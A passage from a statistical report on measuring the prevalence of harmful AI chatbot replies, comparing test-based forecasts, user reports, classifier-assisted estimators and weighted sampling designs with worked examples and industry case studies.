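A change in the test failure rate and the fitted regression can predict opposite changes in the production rate. Failures on the sexual content test rose from 3.9% for GPT-5.2 to 6.7% for GPT-5.4, which correctly suggested that the production rate would rise. But because the regression had a negative slope, it forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9.

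### The previous model's rate as a forecast

Since the developer needs past production rates to fit the line, it could simply predict that the new model will have the same rate as the previous one. This uses less data than the regression and no test at all. Across the nine categories, it was more accurate:

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Median error | Worst error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regression on test failures | 1.9× | over 40× |
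| Geometric mean of the three earlier production rates | 1.6× | about 8× |
| GPT-5.2's production rate | 1.4× | 5× |
| Deployment simulation | 1.5× | 3.5× |

The regression only narrowly beat the previous model's rate in four categories. Across all 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, including forms of deception that had no Challenging Prompts score, using the previous rate as the prediction gave a median error of about 1.5 and a worst error of about 5. This method does well because most rates don't change much between releases, but it can't predict a change. The rate of hate more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a developer who assumed constant rates would have learned this only after release.

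A better regression might combine the two sources. Three models per category provide little data for estimating nine separate slopes, so the developer could give all categories the same slope and let only their average levels differ. Refitting the published figures this way, excluding the extremism category, gives a slope of about 0.23. With that slope, halving the test failure rate predicts a fall of only about 15% in the production rate. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing rises from 0.7 to about 8, much nearer the true 11.4, and the worst error falls from a factor of 16 to about 2.1.

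Even so, the median error for these eight categories is about 1.5, compared with 1.3 when using the previous model's rate as the prediction. This version was also chosen in hindsight, because the separate slopes had failed. Data from more releases could show whether the shared slope holds.

### How strong the comparison is

Williams and colleagues also registered their statistical tests in advance. To compare methods formally, they scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed share of harmful replies $\hat\theta$:

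$$-\{\hat\theta\log p+(1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\}$$

A lower score is better. This score gives more weight to common harms than the ratios in the tables do. The forecast for sexual content, which was half the true rate, therefore worsens the score more than the forecast for extremism, which was too low by a factor of over 40. A developer who cares about rare but severe harms would weigh these errors differently.

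By this measure, deployment simulation did better than the regression on average. The significance test covers all 512 ways of assigning signs to the nine differences between the methods. Of these, 24 favour the simulation at least as much as the observed signs do, which gives a $p$-value of 0.047.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation of the regression's forecasts. Correcting it made the regression more accurate, and the $p$-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers therefore say that readers shouldn't treat the final result as confirmatory. The correction weakened the evidence for their own method, so it doesn't suggest that they were looking for a favourable answer. Even without the mistake, though, the test would have been small, because it covered only nine categories and one new model.

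The researchers also corrected an error that had favoured their method in the comparison with the previous model's rate ($p=0.66$). They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of constant rates look much worse than it was.

### What hard tests remain useful for

OpenAI still runs the Challenging Prompts. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on them for GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses similar hard cases to test protections for users under 18.

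The tests can still compare models on the same difficult prompts with the same grader. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better than deployment simulation for severe but rare risks, where a developer wants to be sure of testing the dangerous case.

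## Correcting and testing with harm labels in the random sample

A developer keeps the text of the turns it randomly sampled, so it can go back and label them for harm. Pollsters who adjust a volunteer panel usually can't return to their random sample to ask a missing question. The harm labels give a direct estimate of prevalence, show how the reports differ from the traffic, and let the developer use the reports without assuming ignorable selection.

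Suppose the developer labels the 100,000 random turns from the invented week without error and finds 20 harmful ones, 10 on each topic. The direct estimate is 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of 4.5. The reports are worth using only if they can improve on this estimate.

### Testing whether selection is ignorable

With harm labels in both samples, the developer can test whether selection is ignorable by comparing the estimates from the weighted reports and the random sample. If selection is ignorable, both estimate the same rate and differ only by chance. When $k$ is 20, the weighted reports give 396 per 100,000 and the random sample gives 20. The standard error of the difference is about 47, so the gap is eight standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

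The developer can also estimate $k$. Within a topic, it is the ratio of harmful to harmless turns among the reports, divided by the same ratio in the random sample:

$$\hat k_{\text{sensitive}}=\frac{200/9{,}990}{10/9{,}990}=20,\qquad \hat k_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{20/8{,}999}{10/89{,}990}=20$$

If $k$ is the same for both topics, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 33. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 20 harmful turns in the random sample, so collecting more reports would hardly narrow the interval.

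The test easily detects a $k$ of 20 but often misses smaller values that still bias the estimate. If $k$ is 2, the weighted reports give 40 on average, twice the true rate, but the standard error of the difference is about 15, so the test would detect the problem only about a quarter of the time. Even with unlimited reports, it would have an 80% chance of detecting selection on harm only if $k$ were above about 1.6 or below about 0.4. A developer who finds no significant difference therefore can't conclude that selection is ignorable.

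Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, turn the comparison into a rule for deciding whether to use the convenience sample. They insert the direct estimate into the equation that defines the doubly robust estimate. If selection is ignorable, the result should differ from zero only by chance, and its standardised square follows a chi-square distribution. They combine the samples if this statistic is small and use only the random sample if it is large. They choose the cutoff to minimise the estimated mean squared error, so it need not be the usual 5% threshold.

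They tested the rule in a simulated population of 100,000, with about 600 people in the random sample and 5,000 in the convenience sample. An unrecorded variable affected the outcome, and they varied how strongly it also affected entry into the convenience sample. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths:

| Method | Selection ignorable | Slightly non-ignorable | Strongly non-ignorable |
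|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample only | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Always combine | 4.1 | 8.1 | 731.7 |
| Test, then decide | 7.6 | 9.4 | 10.4 |

Testing before combining the samples prevented the large error in the last column but lost more than half of the gain in the first, because the test sometimes rejected a good convenience sample. The confidence intervals improved even less. When selection was ignorable, Gao and Yang's intervals were only a tenth narrower than those from the random sample alone, and they contained the true value in 92% of runs instead of 95%. Always combining the samples gave intervals that contained the true value in 85% of runs when ignorability was slightly violated and in 0% when it was strongly violated.

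A convenience sample can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another. Gao and Yang combined a random sample of 1,000 people from one large US survey with 8,459 people from another, and discarded the second survey's weights to make it resemble a convenience sample. The second survey passed the test for education but failed it for employment and retirement, even though the raw figures differed most on education: 39% of people in the random sample had no more than a high school education, compared with 21% in the second survey. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each kind of harm.

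### Averaging the two estimates

If the reports pass the test, the developer can take a weighted average of the direct estimate and the doubly robust one. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, derive the best weight. Let $V_H$ be the variance of the direct estimate, $V_D$ the variance of the doubly robust estimate and $C$ their covariance. The doubly robust estimate should get a weight of

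$$w=\frac{V_H-C}{V_H+V_D-2C}$$

and the direct estimate gets the rest. The covariance is there because both estimates use covariates from the same random sample. If that sample happens to contain too many sensitive turns, for example, both estimates will tend to be too high. Seaman and colleagues show that an earlier claim that the covariance is zero was wrong.

The average is at most twice as efficient as the better of the two estimates, which is equivalent to doubling the sample size. It gains most when the two estimates have equal variances and the covariates are weak predictors of the outcome. If the covariates predicted the outcome perfectly, the two estimates would be identical and averaging them would add nothing.

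Seaman and colleagues applied the method to a British survey of sexual behaviour and four online volunteer surveys from about the same time. They estimated the share of men aged 18 to 44 who had had sex with another man in the previous five years. The random survey gave 3.2%, while the volunteer surveys gave 10.9% before adjustment. Adjusting for basic demographics gave 11.0%, but adjusting for 14 covariates, including sexual identity and attitudes, brought the volunteer figure down to 3.6%. Averaging this with the random survey's estimate gave 3.4%, with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for the random survey alone. As in Pew's tests, the choice of covariates determined whether the adjustment worked, and here one of them, sexual identity, was very closely related to the outcome.

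In the invented week, the gain is small even when selection is ignorable. Topic predicts harm so weakly that the covariance is nearly zero. The estimate from the reports has a standard error of 10.5, so it gets a weight of 0.15, and averaging reduces the overall standard error from 4.5 to 4.1. The developer could get the same reduction by labelling another 18,000 random turns.

The formula can also give the reports far too much weight. In weeks with no harmful ordinary reports, the estimate from reports is about 10 per 100,000, with the misleading standard error of 3.2 described earlier. The formula would then weight that estimate at two thirds. The weighted average would be about 13, and its interval of roughly 8 to 18 would exclude the true rate. The developer can avoid this by setting the weight in advance from the number of harmful reports it normally gets.

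The weight also doesn't account for bias. With $k$ at 20, one week of reports has such a large variance that its weight is less than 1%, and the average is about 23. If the developer pools a year of these reports with the same random sample, the reports' variance shrinks, which raises their weight to about a third and the average to 142.

### The break-even point

How close to 1 must $k$ be for the reports to give a better estimate than the random sample? If there are so many reports that their sampling error is negligible, they are worth about $1/\{(k-1)^2\theta\}$ random turns, as shown earlier. That is more than the $n$ turns in the random sample if

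$$|k-1|<\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\theta}}$$

The product $n\theta$ is the expected number of harmful turns in the random sample. For the reports to give a more accurate estimate than the random sample, $k$ must be within 0.22 of 1 when $n\theta$ is 20, and within 0.11 when it is 80. The reports can therefore tolerate less selection on harm when the random sample is larger, and more when the harm is rarer. If the random sample is expected to contain only one harmful turn, its estimate is so imprecise that reports with a $k$ of up to 2 could be more accurate.

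The sampling error in the reports makes the condition stricter. One week of reports gives a less accurate estimate than the random sample even if $k$ is exactly 1, because its standard error is 10.5, compared with 4.5 for the random sample. A year of reports would give a more accurate estimate than the random sample if $k$ were between about 0.79 and 1.21 and the true rate stayed constant all year.

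Averaging the two estimates helps over a wider range of $k$ than replacing one with the other. With a weight of 0.15 on the week's reports, the average has a lower mean squared error than the random sample alone when $k$ is between about 0.3 and 1.45. But the largest possible gain is small, from 4.5 to 4.1, as already described.

The developer can't use the test to find out which side of the break-even point $k$ is on. At that point, the bias equals one standard error of the direct estimate, so even with unlimited reports, a test at the usual 5% level detects it only about 17% of the time. The size of the random sample doesn't change this, because the break-even point moves closer to 1 as the test becomes more sensitive. The developer needs some other reason to believe that $k$ is close to 1. Ordinary user reports don't provide one, but conversations from users who agreed in advance to share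 everything could, because no harmful reply could have influenced their decision to share.

### Using the reports to train a classifier

The reports can improve the estimate without ignorable selection if the developer uses them to train a classifier. The classifier labels every turn in the traffic, and the random sample shows how far its count is from the truth. Survey statisticians call the result a difference estimator:

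$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the classifier flags turn $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the true label. The first term, $p$, is the share of all $N$ turns that the classifier flags. The second term is the average of $y_i-\hat y_i$ over the $n$ random turns, which corrects for the classifier's errors. Over repeated random samples, the second term averages $\theta-p$, so the sum of the two terms averages $\theta$.

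This argument doesn't depend on how the developer built the classifier. If the classifier flagged every turn, the first term would be 100,000 per 100,000 and the second would be 20 minus 100,000, so their sum would still be 20. Selection on harm can make the classifier less accurate, and so the estimate less precise, but it can't bias the estimate. The doubly robust estimator also corrects an average prediction by an average error, but it measures that error on the reports, where selection distorts the error.

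A high selection ratio may even help, because it gives the classifier more harmful examples to learn from. When $k$ is 20 it has 220, compared with 11 when selection is ignorable. Red-team transcripts can also serve as training data, even though testers invented the conversations. The developer only has to keep the random sample's labels out of the training data, or split the sample so that the classifier never scores a turn it learned from.

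Machine-learning researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes its main strength as staying valid even when the prediction model is wrong. But a valid estimate isn't necessarily more precise. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful turns (a recall of 0.8) and half of its flags are correct (a precision of 0.5). In every 100,000 turns, it flags 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones and misses 4 harmful ones. Its 20 errors equal the number of harmful turns, so using the classifier doesn't reduce the standard error, which is still 4.5.

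The solution is to count each flag as less than one harmful turn. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a tuning parameter, $\lambda$, which determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda)=\bar y_S+\lambda\,(p-\bar{\hat y}_S)$$

where $\bar y_S$ is the share of random turns that are harmful and $\bar{\hat y}_S$ the share that the classifier flags. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate ignores the classifier, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the difference estimator above. For rare harms, the variance is approximately

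$$\frac{\theta+\lambda^2p-2\lambda\theta\times\text{recall}}{n}$$

The best $\lambda$ is $\theta\times\text{recall}/p$, which equals the precision. This makes sense, since a flag that is correct half the time should count as half a harmful turn. At that value, the variance is

$$\frac{\theta}{n}\,(1-\text{recall}\times\text{precision})$$

With a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5, the classifier removes 40% of the variance, which lowers the standard error from 4.5 to about 3.5.

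Suppose the true rate is 20 harmful turns per 100,000, but a random sample of 100,000 turns contains 24. The classifier flags 38 turns in the sample but only 32 per 100,000 in the whole traffic, so the sample probably contains too many harmful turns by chance. The tuned estimate is $24+0.5\times(32-38)=21$ per 100,000, which is closer to the true rate.

The table shows how the gain depends on the classifier. The last column gives the number of random turns the developer would have to label to get the same precision without a classifier.

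| Recall | Precision | Standard error, $\lambda=1$ | Standard error, best $\lambda$ | Equivalent labelled turns |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 118,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 167,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 131,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 526,000 |

The first row could describe a classifier that learned to recognise what users complain about and misses harmful answers they like, though it still helps a little. The third row is the example judge from the second section. With the Rogan–Gladen correction and 100,000 human labels, that judge gave a standard error of about 8, which was worse than not using it. With the same labels and the best $\lambda$, the standard error is 3.9. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, while the tuned estimator also counts the harmful turns they identify.

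*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples, even the untuned estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version has the smallest variance of any well-behaved estimator that uses the same labels.

The developer has to estimate $\lambda$, and the guarantee that tuning never hurts applies only to large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that in finite samples, predictions help only if their correlation with the true labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. For normally distributed data, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or about 0.003 with 100,000 labels. The classifier in the example has a correlation of about 0.63, but harm labels are far from normally distributed, and only about 32 flagged turns in the sample carry information about $\lambda$.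 However, the standard error isn't very sensitive to $\lambda$, and would still be 3.6 if $\lambda$ were 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. The developer can also take $\lambda$ from an earlier week, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased because the value doesn't depend on the current labels.

Using one $\lambda$ for all traffic can lose most of the benefit of a classifier that is accurate on only some topics. Suppose that in every 100,000 turns, the classifier flags 10 sensitive turns, of which 8 are harmful, and 500 ordinary turns, of which 2 are harmful. Its overall precision is 2%, and the best single $\lambda$ leaves the standard error almost unchanged. If the developer ignores the flags on ordinary turns, the standard error falls to 3.7. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves more generally that leaving out some of the predictions can reduce the variance. Reports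 from the invented week could easily produce a classifier like this, since only 20 of their 220 harmful turns are on ordinary topics.

Running a classifier on all 10,000,000 turns may be expensive, but scoring a second random sample of 1,000,000 turns instead raises the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.6. Those turns must come from the same traffic as the labelled sample. If the classifier also scored temporary chats, which the labelled sample excludes, the correction would no longer cancel the classifier's errors.

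### Reusing an earlier selection ratio

Labelling 100,000 turns every week is a lot of work, so a developer might do it for one month and then rely on reports. In each later week, it would divide that week's weighted estimate by the $k$ from the labelled month. Suppose the month's four random samples contain 80 harmful turns in total. If $k$ stays the same, the standard error for a new week is about 3.5 per 100,000, which is smaller than the standard error from labelling another 100,000 turns.

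This advantage disappears if $k$ drifts by more than about 14% in either direction, because the bias then outweighs the gain in precision. Larger shifts are plausible. In the newspaper survey described earlier, the odds of readers joining the opt-in part rose by about 80% in one year. In the example where users complained less about harmless replies, $k$ rose by 50%, from 20 to 30.

The developer can avoid that second kind of drift by carrying over the share of each topic's harmful turns that users report, instead of $k$. That share is 20% for sensitive topics and 2% for ordinary ones. In a later week with 200 harmful reports on sensitive topics and 20 on ordinary ones, the developer would estimate $200/0.2+20/0.02=2{,}000$ harmful turns. This calculation doesn't use the number of harmless reports, so changes in that number don't affect the estimate.

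*SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failure rates, uses the same arithmetic. It multiplies the share of cases that its detector flags by the detector's precision, then divides by its recall. If we treat user reporting as a detector, its recall in the invented week is 11% and its precision is 1.1%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 20. The formula is exact only if precision and recall don't change in the new population. According to *SCARCE*, this should hold when harmless cases lie far from the detector's threshold. User reports don't meet that condition, since about 99% of them concern harmless turns. A developer can measure the precision again each week by labelling the reports, but can't measure the recall without a new random sample.

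Recall can change even if users behave as before, because a new model may produce a different mix of harms. Suppose again that users recognise half of the harmful turns and are 20 times as likely to report those turns as they are to report harmless ones, which makes the average $k$ about 10.5. The developer then fixes half of the recognised harms and none of the others. True prevalence falls from 20 to 15, but dividing the new weighted estimate by the old $k$ gives about 10.5. The developer would believe it had nearly halved the rate of harm, when the rate had fallen by only a quarter. This error is likely because companies tend to fix the problems that users report.

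Labelling a small random sample each month is only a rough check on $k$. If the sample has 25,000 turns, about five of them harmful, $k$ would have to change by a factor of about 2.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. The best time to label a full sample is after a new model release or a change to the report button, when $k$ is most likely to have changed.

### When the random sample has no labels

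If privacy rules prevent the developer from labelling the random sample, it can try to model how reporting depends on harm. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, add the outcome to the usual logistic model of participation:

$$\log\frac{P(R=1\mid x,y)}{P(R=0\mid x,y)}=\alpha+\beta^{\mathsf T}x+\gamma y$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, selection is ignorable. When reports are rare, $k$ is approximately $e^{\gamma}$, so a $k$ of 20 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 3.

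Finding $\gamma$ is difficult. In the invented week, the developer knows the reporting rate for each of the two topics, but the model has three unknowns, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. So for any value of $\gamma$, some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will reproduce the data exactly. Covariates with many values can sometimes determine $\gamma$, but the estimate then depends on the logistic curve having exactly the right shape.

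Liu and colleagues show that one extra variable, called an instrument, can identify the model. It must help predict the outcome but must not affect participation once we know the outcome and the other covariates. Suppose that half of the sensitive turns in the invented week are randomly assigned to an older version of the AI model, and that users can't tell which version they have. The older version produces 150 harmful turns per 100,000 and the newer one 50. If users report harmless replies from both at the same rate, the version is an instrument.

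| Version | Sensitive turns | Harmful reports | Harmless reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older | 500,000 | 150 | 4,992.5 |
| Newer | 500,000 | 50 | 4,997.5 |

The older version has 500 more harmful turns and therefore 500 fewer harmless ones. The extra harmful turns added 100 reports, while having fewer harmless turns reduced reports by 5. Dividing 100 by 5 gives a $k$ of 20, without any labels from the random sample.

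With real data, this calculation would fail. The number of harmless reports for each version varies by chance, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 100, 20 times the signal of 5. To make the signal twice as large as the noise, the developer would need 1,600 weeks of data like this, or about 31 years. The assumption about harmless reports would also have to hold almost perfectly. If the older version's harmless replies drew just 1% more complaints, perhaps because they were slower, $k$ would come out negative.

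The method works better for common outcomes, because a large difference between groups in how many people have the outcome then also substantially changes how many don't. Liu and colleagues applied it to a Spanish survey about mood during the COVID-19 pandemic, where people in a good mood may have been more willing to take part. They also found that double robustness no longer holds when participation depends on the outcome. The analyst must use the participation model to adjust the pattern in the convenience sample before predicting the outcome in the population, so an error in that model affects both parts of the estimator.

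### A range of plausible selection ratios

If the data can't determine $k$, the developer can still calculate what each value would imply. Let $s$ be the share of reports on a topic that are harmful. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{s}{k-(k-1)s}$$

In the invented week, $s$ is 1,963 per 100,000 for sensitive reports and 222 for ordinary ones. Applying the formula to each topic and weighting by their shares of the traffic gives these estimates:

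| Assumed $k$ | Prevalence per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 783 |
| 1 | 396 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 8 |

If evidence from similar products suggested that $k$ was between 5 and 50, the prevalence would be between 8 and 80. Allowing for sampling error in the reports widens the range to about 6 to 98. More reports could narrow it only to 8 to 80, because the remaining uncertainty comes from $k$.

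Some limits on the harm rate don't depend on the exact value of $k$. The week's traffic contains at least the 220 harmful turns that users reported, or 2.2 per 100,000. If users are at least as likely to report harmful turns as harmless ones on the same topic ($k \geq 1$), the rate is at most 396 per 100,000, apart from sampling error. That assumption may be reasonable for violent threats, but $k$ could be below 1 for flattery or sexual content that users asked for, and then the upper limit wouldn't hold.

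A wide range may still be enough for a decision. Suppose the developer would delay a release if the rate exceeded 100 per 100,000. The reports are consistent with such a rate only if $k$ is below about 4, so the developer only needs to judge whether $k$ is above 4.

When possible, labeling even a small random sample is usually a better use of time than refining the range of $k$. A sample of 10,000 turns with two harmful ones gives a 95% interval of 2.4 to 72 per 100,000, which is narrower than 6 to 98 and requires no assumption about who reports what.

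## Sampling suspected harms more heavily, with known chances

A developer that can label 100,000 turns each week can label suspicious turns at a higher rate than others, provided it sets each turn's chance of selection in advance and records it. It can then correct for this uneven sampling with weights, as the first section described, without assuming ignorable selection.

### Dividing by the chance of selection

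Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that turn $i$ enters the sample $S$, and $N$ the number of turns in the traffic. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, counts each harmful turn in the sample as $1/\pi_i$ turns:

$$\hat\theta_{HT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Turn $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and, when included, adds $y_i/\pi_i$, so on average it adds exactly $y_i$ for any nonzero $\pi_i$.

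The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for samples drawn one turn at a time with replacement, so that the same turn can come up twice. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing turn $i$ on any one draw, and $J_1,\dots,J_m$ are the turns drawn, then

$$\hat\theta_{HH}=\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{y_{J_j}}{p_{J_j}}$$

The two estimators nearly agree when every turn has only a small chance of selection.

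Both also require positivity, meaning that every turn has a nonzero chance of selection. A harmful turn with no chance of selection never enters the sum, so the estimate is too low on average.

### The invented week with a classifier

The classifier from the previous section, with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5, flags 3,200 of the week's 10,000,000 turns, and 1,600 of those are harmful. The developer labels all 3,200 and uses the other 96,800 labels on a random sample of the unflagged turns.

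| Group | Turns | Harmful turns | Labels | Each label counts as | Harmful turns found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1 turn | 1,600 |
| Unflagged | 9,996,800 | 400 | 96,800 | 103 turns | 3.9 on average |

The average estimate is $1{,}600+3.9\times 103$, or 2,000 harmful turns, which is the correct rate of 20 per 100,000. The flagged group adds no sampling error because the developer has labelled all of it. The standard error comes entirely from the 400 harmful turns that the classifier missed:

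$$\frac{\sqrt{400\times 103}}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 2.0\text{ per }100{,}000$$

A simple random sample of 100,000 turns has a standard error of 4.5, and simple random sampling would need about 480,000 labels to match the precision of this sample. The difference estimator, using the same classifier, reduced the standard error only to 3.5 because only about 32 of its labelled turns were flagged.

A worse classifier makes the estimate less precise but leaves its average at 20:

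| Classifier | Labels spent on flagged turns | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall 0.8, precision 0.5 | 3,200 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Recall 0.8, precision 0.1 | 16,000 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Recall 0.4, precision 0.25 | 3,200 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Flags 3,200 turns at random | 3,200 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Flags 90,000 turns at random | 90,000 | 20 | 14 |

Recall matters a great deal, but precision hardly matters as long as there are few enough flagged outputs to label them all. In the last row, the developer used most of its labels on outputs chosen by a useless score, and a simple random sample would have given a much better estimate.

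If the developer labelled only the flagged turns, it would estimate a rate of 16 with the first classifier and 8 with the third. Harm would therefore appear to have halved if the classifier's performance fell from the first's level to the third's.

The unflagged sample contains so few harmful turns that the usual confidence interval can mislead. In about one week in fifty, the sample contains none, and the developer would calculate a rate of 16 per 100,000 with a standard error of zero. Each of the judge's false positives in this sample also counts as 103 harmful turns. The example judge would wrongly label about 48 of the 96,800 sampled turns as harmful, which would add 50 per 100,000 to the estimate. People should therefore check all of the roughly 50 turns in this sample that the judge labels harmful.

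### Choosing the chances

YouTube has used this kind of sampling to measure how many videos break its rules. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, shows that the best chance of selecting an item is proportional to $\sqrt{g}$, where $g$ is the share of items with the same classifier score that are violations. In the invented week, $g$ is 0.5 for flagged turns and 0.00004 for the rest, so a flagged turn should be about 112 times as likely to be selected. Labelling every flagged turn makes each one 103 times as likely, which is close to the best ratio.

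The developer has to estimate $g$ from past samples, and a bad estimate can reintroduce bias. If no past violation had a low score, a simple estimate of $g$ for low scores is zero. The rule then never samples low-scoring items again, so the developer can't find out if the estimate is wrong. Liu recommends a defensive mixture, which makes a share $\lambda$ of the draws by simple random sampling and the rest by the score-based design. No item can then count for more than $1/\lambda$ times what it would in a simple random sample. Typical values of $\lambda$ are between 0.1 and 0.5.

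Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimate. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the items still waiting mostly have low scores, and the finished ones overstate the rate. Weighting the rate in each score range by that range's share of traffic corrects this, but only if violations are as likely to be waiting as other items with the same score. This is the ignorable selection assumption again, but it applies only to the small set of items still waiting and is no longer needed once the reviews are done.

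With these methods, YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed its confidence intervals by more than 30%. In simulations resembling its data, intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 items. A version of the Wilson interval that treats each score range separately did better.

When no past samples exist, the developer can label a small pilot sample in each score range. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) used pilots to estimate how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed among 1.7 million comments. The filter was 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. The best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. However, 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, about 200 times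 the invented week's rate of 20 per 100,000. At that lower rate, a pilot of a few hundred turns would usually find no harmful outputs in the low-scoring ranges, where the developer most needs an estimate.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run such a system every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each post $j$ the weight

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of times people saw the post that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every post's chance above zero. New posts without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median, so they can also enter the sample. For a chatbot, $C_j$ is usually 1, so the weight would reduce to the risk score plus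 $\epsilon$.

To draw the sample, the system picks a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates $-\log(U)/w_j$, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. This is the method from the second section, except that posts with larger weights tend to get smaller results. A separate judge then labels the sampled posts, so the risk score affects which posts Pinterest examines but is never used as a label.

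In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times what it was when Pinterest sampled by views alone. The evidence on bias comes from a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 labels, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. When $\gamma$ is that high, a few low-scoring posts that happen to enter the sample get very large weights.

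The simulation also tested the effect of an outdated risk score. As the score got worse at separating violations from other posts, the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. Whenever Pinterest updates its risk model, it calculates the rate with both the old and new scores to check that the two results agree.

Pinterest monitors the weights with Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the number of views that a sampled post represents. It falls when a few posts have much larger weights than the rest, but it stayed roughly flat as the score became outdated, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found. The measure also can't show how much precision a design gains for rare harms. In the invented week, the effective sample size is about 97,000, slightly less than the number of labels, although the estimate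 is as precise as one from 480,000 random turns.

*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to product experiments. Pinterest uses labelled samples to estimate how often posts with each risk score break the rules, then applies those rates to the much larger logs of an experiment. This requires fewer labels, but unlike the daily estimate, it depends on those rates staying accurate.

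### User reports as part of the risk score

The developer can let a user report raise a turn's risk score without biasing the estimate, because the estimator divides by the resulting chance of selection. This holds whether users report harmful turns 20 times as often as harmless ones or half as often. A news story that prompts many reports would affect the precision of the estimate but not its average.

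This works only if the developer sets the chances before the draw and sticks to them. If a reviewer sees an alarming report and adds the reported turn to the sample by hand, that turn is there because it was harmful, and no recorded chance can correct for that.

Reports are a weak risk score on their own. When $k$ is 20, the invented week has 19,209 reports, of which 220 are harmful. Labelling all of them and spending the remaining labels at random gives a standard error of 4.7, slightly higher than if the developer ignored the reports. The reports use up 19% of the labels but contain only 11% of the harmful turns. Under the square-root rule, the developer would sample reported turns at about eight times the rate of others, which would lower the standard error to 4.3.

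Reports are more useful for training the classifier, as in the previous section. The random part of the sample then accounts for any harms the classifier misses.

### Harms too rare for any traffic sample

Unequal sampling can find only harms that have occurred. A failure that happens once in 100 million turns will probably not appear in the invented week. The developer can still estimate $\mu(t)$, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt $t$.

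Importance sampling does this with answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If $p(a\mid t)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $a$ and $q(a\mid t)$ the altered version's, the estimate from $n$ answers is

$$\hat\mu(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(a_i\mid t)}{q(a_i\mid t)}\,y_i$$

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator applied to possible answers instead of turns. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered version makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, so that it answers harmfully one time in five. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, which gives a total of 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the developer would probably see no harmful ones.

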